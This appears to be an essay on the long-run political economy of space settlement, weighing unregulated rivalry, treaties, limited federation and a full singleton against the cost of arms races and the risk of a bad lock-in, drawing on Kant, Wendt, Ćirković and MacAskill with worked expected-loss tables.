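People have complained about the price of armed peace for centuries. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that states gradually abolish their standing armies. Otherwise, he thought, they would compete without limit to arm more men, until peace became more oppressive than a short war and they attacked to escape the burden. A few years earlier, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay had made a similar case for a federal government in America. According to Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, Hamilton and Jay warned that separate American countries would need expensive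 armies to defend against each other, and that frightened citizens would give up liberties for safety.

Kant did not want a world government. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt explains that Kant doubted anyone could enforce laws across the whole planet, expected states to refuse to give up their sovereignty, and feared despotism. Kant settled for a voluntary federation with no power to coerce its members.

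Wendt thinks history will go further and end in a world state, which he guessed would take 100 to 200 years. In his theory, states begin as enemies that recognize no rights in each other. Equal rivals must constantly make preparations for war that "drain societal resources", until one of them wins or both tire and accept each other's right to exist. States then form a society that fights only limited wars, later a world society that settles disputes peacefully, and then a system of collective security in which each state defends the others. Wendt expects even this system to be unstable and give way to a world state, because any member can still leave and rearm.

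Saving resources helps this process, since two states at peace can both spend less on arms. But most of the pressure in Wendt's theory comes from military competition, which keeps making war more destructive, and from the struggle of people and groups for recognition as equals. War's growing destructiveness is a reason to fear catastrophe, and the growth might stop at technological maturity, while the struggle for recognition isn't about resources.

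Wendt cites an estimate that the number of independent political communities fell from 600,000 in 1000 BC to about 200 today. That happened on one planet, where every power could eventually reach every other, so it is weak evidence about powers around different stars. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that very little apart from death lies beyond human choice. Even if a world state were inevitable, it could do more harm than good.

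### Unification by war or by consent

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe come closer to arguing from waste alone: "War is inefficient, but so is a costly peace." They compare conquest to the price wars that John D. Rockefeller fought in the 1870s, which lost money for a while but drove his competitors out of business and ended the expense of competing with them.

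Companies can also merge, and states can federate. Federation is better than conquest because it ends the arms race without a war. But rivals often fail to federate because neither can be sure the other will keep sharing power, and because people are attached to their own nations. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe think conquest can still be better than a costly and risky peace when federation fails. In their view, keeping the Union together was reason enough to fight the American Civil War, apart from ending slavery.

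They don't extend this to the whole world. Their argument favours unifying regions that are easy to conquer from inside and hard to attack from outside, such as Great Britain and Honshu. It doesn't extend across oceans or mountain ranges, where defenders have the advantage. They also say that their model leaves out the benefits of political competition, such as the art and learning of rival cities in ancient Greece and Renaissance Italy, and the danger that a bad regime becomes harder to remove once it controls more territory.

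In space, the closest thing to an island might be a star system, or perhaps a whole galaxy, because the nearest neighbours have the most to fear from each other. The case for conquest is weakest between galaxies, because conquest there would take the most resources and save the least on shields.

### Preventing wars and saving resources

An exchange about settling space shows how different the argument from waste is from the argument from danger. Torres, a philosopher writing in Nautilus in 2018, expects settlers to diverge into species whose minds and cultures differ too much for them to trust one another. Each would arm out of fear, and deterrence would fail because victims couldn't identify their attackers. A common government couldn't keep order either, because even a message to Gliese 581 d, a fairly close planet, takes 20 years. Torres concludes that settling space could make human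 extinction more likely.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković disagrees in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He expects the defenders of a planetary system to have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance, supply and concentrating their forces. He thinks plunder wouldn't be worthwhile, because desperate defenders could destroy whatever the attackers had come for, and billions of undefended stars would be available. He also argues that history's worst crimes came from attempts to suppress diversity, and he thinks it conceivable that every realistic form of single authority would be morally repugnant.

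Even if Ćirković is right about war, the waste would remain, because defenders have the advantage only if they have built defences, and rivals would race for the undefended stars. Torres's doubts about a common government also matter less if its purpose is to save resources. A 40-year delay would make police too late to stop a massacre, but a ruling that ended an arms race after the same delay would still save nearly everything the race would have used over a billion years.

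Ćirković's moral objection, however, becomes stronger, because someone might accept severe limits on freedom to prevent extinction but not to save 1% of resources.

### Four arrangements

A single government is only one way to save these resources. The powers could also sign treaties, or form a federation that controls organized violence and divides unclaimed resources but leaves everything else to its members. Wendt's world state is of this limited kind. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), Wendt suggested that countries could keep their own armed forces, much as American states keep their own National Guard, and still make their own decisions about tax, education and culture. They would lose only the right to use force without common approval.

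If such a federation could stop any challenge to its authority, it would already be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. In the table, a "full singleton" is one that also governs most other things. The rows are the five kinds of cost that rivalry can bring.

| Kind of cost | Unregulated rivalry | Treaties | Limited federation | Full singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms and shields | Full cost | Lower, but each power keeps enough to deter a surprise attack | Low, plus a common force | Low, plus garrisons |
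| Defensive posture | Full cost | Nearly full cost | Falls as members come to trust the common force | Low |
| Races for unclaimed resources | Full cost | None among signers, if they agree on shares | None | None |
| Change in values | Selection for growth and security continues | Continues, perhaps more slowly | Continues inside each territory | Can stop, though perhaps at the wrong point |
| Making and policing agreements | None | Inspections and long bargaining | Inspections, courts and a common force | Wide monitoring, disagreement and fights over control |

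Treaties help least with defensive posture. A power can rebuild scrapped missiles if a treaty fails, but laser attacks come without warning, so it would need to trust its neighbours almost completely before it stopped dodging. Treaties also do little about locusts unless they restrict the kinds of minds each power creates at home.

*The Optimal Degree of Centralization* (Zheng 2016) gives some theoretical support for the limited federation. In its model, either of two regions may pillage the other. A centre takes some power from both and helps the victim of any attack. If it takes enough, it deters war, so both regions can safely produce more, but losing power also makes them less productive. The best arrangement balances the two effects. When regions don't need much power to produce, some centralization does better than none.

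Advanced AI might make treaties almost as reliable as a government. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how two countries could build a treaty into the goals of all their military and police AI systems, if each could verify the goals of the other's systems. But a treaty that nobody can break is also hard to correct, so its terms would matter as much as a government's constitution.

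### How risky can a singleton be and still be worthwhile?

Over a long future, any one-time sacrifice needed for unification looks small, but the risk that the authority goes permanently wrong does not, because the harm would continue for as long as the authority lasted, perhaps a billion years.

Suppose that rivalry costs 1% of all resources. A singleton would save this 1%, but it has a 5% chance of locking in a future that is only half as good. The expected loss is 5% of 50%, or 2.5%, so the civilization does better to put up with the rivalry. The answer flips once rivalry costs more than 2.5%. If the singleton uses up a share s of resources itself, has a probability p of going wrong, and loses a share L of the future's value when it does, it is worthwhile if rivalry costs more than about

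s + pL

With s at zero, this gives the following break-even burdens.

| Chance that the singleton goes wrong | If the result is half as good | If the result is worthless | If the result is as bad as a good future is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The last column is there because some governments would be worse than having nobody at all. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might, for example, torture their enemies for entertainment. If rivalry uses up 1% of resources, a singleton with even a 0.5% chance of turning out that badly would only break even.

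Rivalry can also go wrong, so p should be only the extra risk from unifying. Independent powers could lock in bad constitutions of their own, or lose ground to locusts. If rivalry has a 4% chance of leading to a future half as good and a singleton has a 5% chance, unifying adds an expected loss of 0.5%. The singleton is then the better choice, even though rivalry wastes only 1%.

For someone who cares only about the expected total, a singleton isn't worse just because one failure could affect everything, though people often object to it on those grounds. Ten independent powers that each have a 5% chance of going wrong lose the same share on average as a singleton with a 5% chance, if the failures are equally severe. The singleton is worse on this count only if it is more likely to go wrong than a typical independent power. It might be, because it has no competitors to learn from and its citizens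 have nowhere else to go. It might also be less likely to, if many powers designed it together and checked each other's proposals. There is no good evidence either way, since no singleton has ever existed.

Comparing a singleton only with unregulated rivalry makes it look better than it is. The table uses invented figures for all four arrangements and assumes that any failure halves the value of the future. The third column shows only the risk each arrangement adds beyond the risk under rivalry.

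| Arrangement | Resources it uses up or leaves wasted | Added chance of going wrong | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated rivalry | 3% | 0 | 3% |
| Treaties | 1.5% | 0 | 1.5% |
| Limited federation | 0.7% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Full singleton | 0.5% | 5% | 3% |

On these figures, a full singleton does no better than having no agreement. It saves only 0.2% more than the federation, so its added chance of going wrong would have to be below 1.4% for it to beat the federation. The federation's lead over treaties also depends on a low added risk. If that risk were 2% instead of 1%, the federation's total loss would be 1.7%, and treaties would be the best choice.

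A limited federation also might not stay limited, since whoever commands the common force could use it to seize more authority. MacAskill describes how a government that could guarantee its hold on power for only 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. Letting members keep their own shields would make this harder but bring back some of the expense the federation was supposed to end.

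### What is a lost percent worth?

These calculations assume that value rises in proportion to resources. The table changes only that assumption and keeps the 5% chance of a future half as good.

| How value rises with resources | Value lost with 1% of resources | Burden at which a singleton breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| With the square | 2% | 1.3% |
| In proportion | 1% | 2.5% |
| With the square root | 0.5% | 4.9% |
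| By the same amount for each tenfold increase, up to 10²⁰ stars | 0.02% | 68% |

In the last row, a singleton with this much risk is worth having only if rivalry would consume more than two thirds of all the stars. Someone with such values also has good reason to dislike relying on a single power. If one flourishing galaxy achieves most of what matters, ten independent powers are almost certain to produce at least one, whereas a singleton has only one chance.

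Value might instead rise faster than resources. In the 2026 online debate about racing for galaxies, one participant suggested that this could happen if computers used black holes to get rid of their waste heat. Erasing information creates entropy (roughly, disorder) that has to go somewhere, and the amount a black hole can hold rises with the square of its mass. Suppose ten powers each have a black hole with 1 unit of mass that can hold 1 unit of entropy. Together the ten holes can hold 10 units, but a single hole with all their mass could hold 100. If value were proportional to how much of this computing a civilization could do, staying separate would lose 90% of the value, which is far more than any realistic arms burden.

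This argument depends heavily on one piece of physics. Computers that erased very little information would gain less from a larger black hole. Moving most of a galaxy's mass to one place would take a huge amount of energy and time, and cosmic expansion puts most galaxies out of each other's reach. The powers could also share a black hole under a treaty without merging their governments. But sharing would require much more trust than leaving each other alone, so a civilization that expected to compute this way would have a much stronger reason to unify.

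### Dividing the stars once

Waste alone gives a civilization little reason to unify quickly. If rivalry wastes 1% of output, delaying unification for a million years loses 10,000 years' output, which is 0.001% of what the civilization would produce in a billion years. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of locking in a future half as good from 5% to 4.997%. Watching different governments succeed and fail for a million years would surely reduce it by more.

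The division of unclaimed resources can't wait in the same way. Because strong defences could make first possession permanent, MacAskill expects the final distribution of star systems to depend heavily on the first one, even if owners later trade or give away some systems. Under a finders-keepers rule, the groups with the most power when settlement begins would keep it for good, while an auction would give lasting power to the richest groups. A rule based on fairness could also turn out badly if its principles were mistaken.

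The terms of this division could easily matter more than the ongoing costs of rivalry. Suppose some owners would use their stars well and others only half as well. Moving 2% of the stars from the worse owners to the better ones would then be worth as much as eliminating a permanent 1% burden. If a hasty division gave the better owners 50% of the stars when a careful one would have given them 70%, the loss would equal that from a permanent 10% burden.

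Strong defences would also make a good division easier to keep. Once each power had settled its share and built its defences, it would not need a government to protect its claim. The authority that divided the stars could then shrink or dissolve, which would leave it less time to go wrong. This would not work where neighbours live close together and the defender's advantage is small, and it would not limit what powers did inside their own borders.

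A temporary authority would still have to decide permanently how to divide the stars, probably early, when people knew least about what they wanted from them. It could divide only half at first and leave the rest for later generations to allocate. But someone would have to keep settlers out of the reserved half, perhaps for millions of years, and whoever had the power to do that could also take that half for themselves.
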